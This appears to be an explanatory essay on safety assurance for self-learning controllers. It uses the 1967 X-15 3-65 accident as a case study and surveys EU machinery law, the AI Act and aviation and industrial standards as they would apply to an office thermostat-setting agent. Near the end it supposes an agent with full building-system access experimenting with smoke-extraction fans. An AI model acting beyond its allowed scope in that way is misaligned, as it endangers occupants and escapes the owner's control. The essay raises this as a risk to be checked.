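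On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on a mission full of scientific experiments. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs what happened.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The aircraft launches from a B-52 bomber |
| 10:31:07 | The motor of an experimental probe produces electrical arcing, which disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes |
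| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports the loss of the pitch and roll dampers; ground control goes on telling him that the flight looks good |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to direct control of the small steering rockets |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The adaptive controller drives the surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
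| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams died in the accident. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and a speed near Mach 5. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) write in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* that this was the only aerospace flight accident to have killed a crew in a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

Experts divide the blame differently. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, concentrate on the controller. They reproduced its behaviour in a detailed simulation and proposed an adaptive design with a mathematical guarantee. Barshi and colleagues agree that the controller's oscillations destroyed the aircraft but place much of the responsibility elsewhere. The arcing started the trouble, and managers had not required environmental tests of the probe because they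 didn't consider it critical to the flight. Ground control saw signs of malfunction but didn't warn Adams or abort the mission, though doing so would very likely have saved the aircraft. Adams's main instrument could display two different things on the same dial, and he probably misread it under an extreme workload. He also seems to have forgotten to disengage the adaptive controller when he switched to manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations.

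These accounts are compatible. The other failures led to the spin, and the controller led to the break-up after the aircraft had come out of it. A better adaptive rule might have prevented the break-up, but it would not have fixed the instruments or made ground control speak up.

Adams could switch the adaptive controller off, but he was overloaded and had only 17 seconds between the start of the oscillations and the break-up to notice the problem and act. An automatic switch to a fixed gain might have worked.

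The 64 flights without a loss were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. After them, an inspector could have been 95 per cent confident only that the risk of a loss was below about 4.6 per cent per flight. That figure applies only if the flights were repetitions of the same test, but the last flight combined a new electrical fault with a known weakness of the controller. Inspectors would have far less evidence about an agent that changes more than 100,000 numbers in its networks every night.

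### What the rules require

The most specific law for machines that learn is the European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which will apply from 20 January 2027. Its strictest procedures cover safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, if they perform a safety function. A safety component is a part or program, sold separately, that protects people but that the machine doesn't need to work. The same procedures apply to learning systems built into a machine to perform a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, states that an independent body must assess these products.

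The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safeguard. A filter that retrains itself would fall into the strictest group, while a fixed logic unit that performs the same safety function is on a second list with its own procedures.

The manufacturer must also set limits for the control system's safety functions during its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and the regulation explicitly applies this to the learning phase. Self-evolving machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, people must be able to correct them at any time, and software that performs a safety function must keep a record of its safety decisions for a year. These requirements apply only where a corresponding hazard exists, so they don't forbid exploration, but the manufacturer has to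 know the hazards before the machine starts to learn.

The regulation also requires the European Commission to take into account how reversible the possible harm is when it considers whether a type of machine needs stricter assessment.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses on this list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws.

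The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models frozen before approval. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the main general standard for electronic safety systems, advises against using AI to correct faults at the upper three of its four safety levels. CISA and its partners say that current AI standards mostly suit ordinary computer systems rather than industrial equipment, and that AI may not meet the safety standards such equipment requires.

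Consider an agent that only chooses thermostat settings in an ordinary office, where separate devices protect the boiler and the pipes.

| Rule | Would it reach this agent? |
|---|---|
| EU machinery law, strictest procedures | No, because the agent performs no safety function |
| EU machinery law, general requirements | Possibly, if a manufacturer sells the agent as part of a machine such as an air-handling unit, and then only for hazards that exist |
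| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Probably not, because the list concerns critical infrastructure, such as a district heating network |
| Aviation guidance | No |
| IEC 61508 | Not for the agent, though it may apply to the devices that protect the boiler |
| CISA's guidance | Only as voluntary advice, mainly for critical infrastructure; its definition of operational technology does include building management systems |

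An installer who adds the agent to existing machinery also has to consider whether this creates a new hazard. Under the machinery regulation, an unplanned change counts as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard and makes extra protective measures necessary. But in most offices, the owner, the installer and perhaps their insurers would decide whether to let such an agent explore.

### Could the demands be too strict?

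Some of the advice for power stations would be too expensive to follow in an office. If a manager had to approve all 144 of the agent's daily decisions, at ten seconds each, the work would take 24 minutes and cost $24 at $60 an hour, but the agent saves $13 a day. A single office would need more than ten years of savings to recover the cost of a $50,000 independent assessment. If each building's agent learns something different, the manufacturer couldn't easily spread that cost over thousands of buildings.

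Excessive caution does harm that accident reports don't record. Buildings use a large share of the world's energy, and a controller that is never used outside the laboratory saves none of it. If the worst likely result of exploration is a few uncomfortable rooms, an owner can reasonably accept that risk without a certificate. The machinery regulation allows for this by tying its requirements to actual hazards.

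The weak point in this argument is judging what is low-risk. Nobody tested the X-15's probe for arcing because the aircraft could fly without it, but the probe shared an electrical system with equipment the pilot depended on. An office agent may seem harmless because it only saves energy, but the owner should check what else it can control before exempting it. An agent that can only change thermostats by half a degree needs little scrutiny. However, many building management systems also run smoke-extraction fans, and an agent with full access to such a system could experiment with the fans too.
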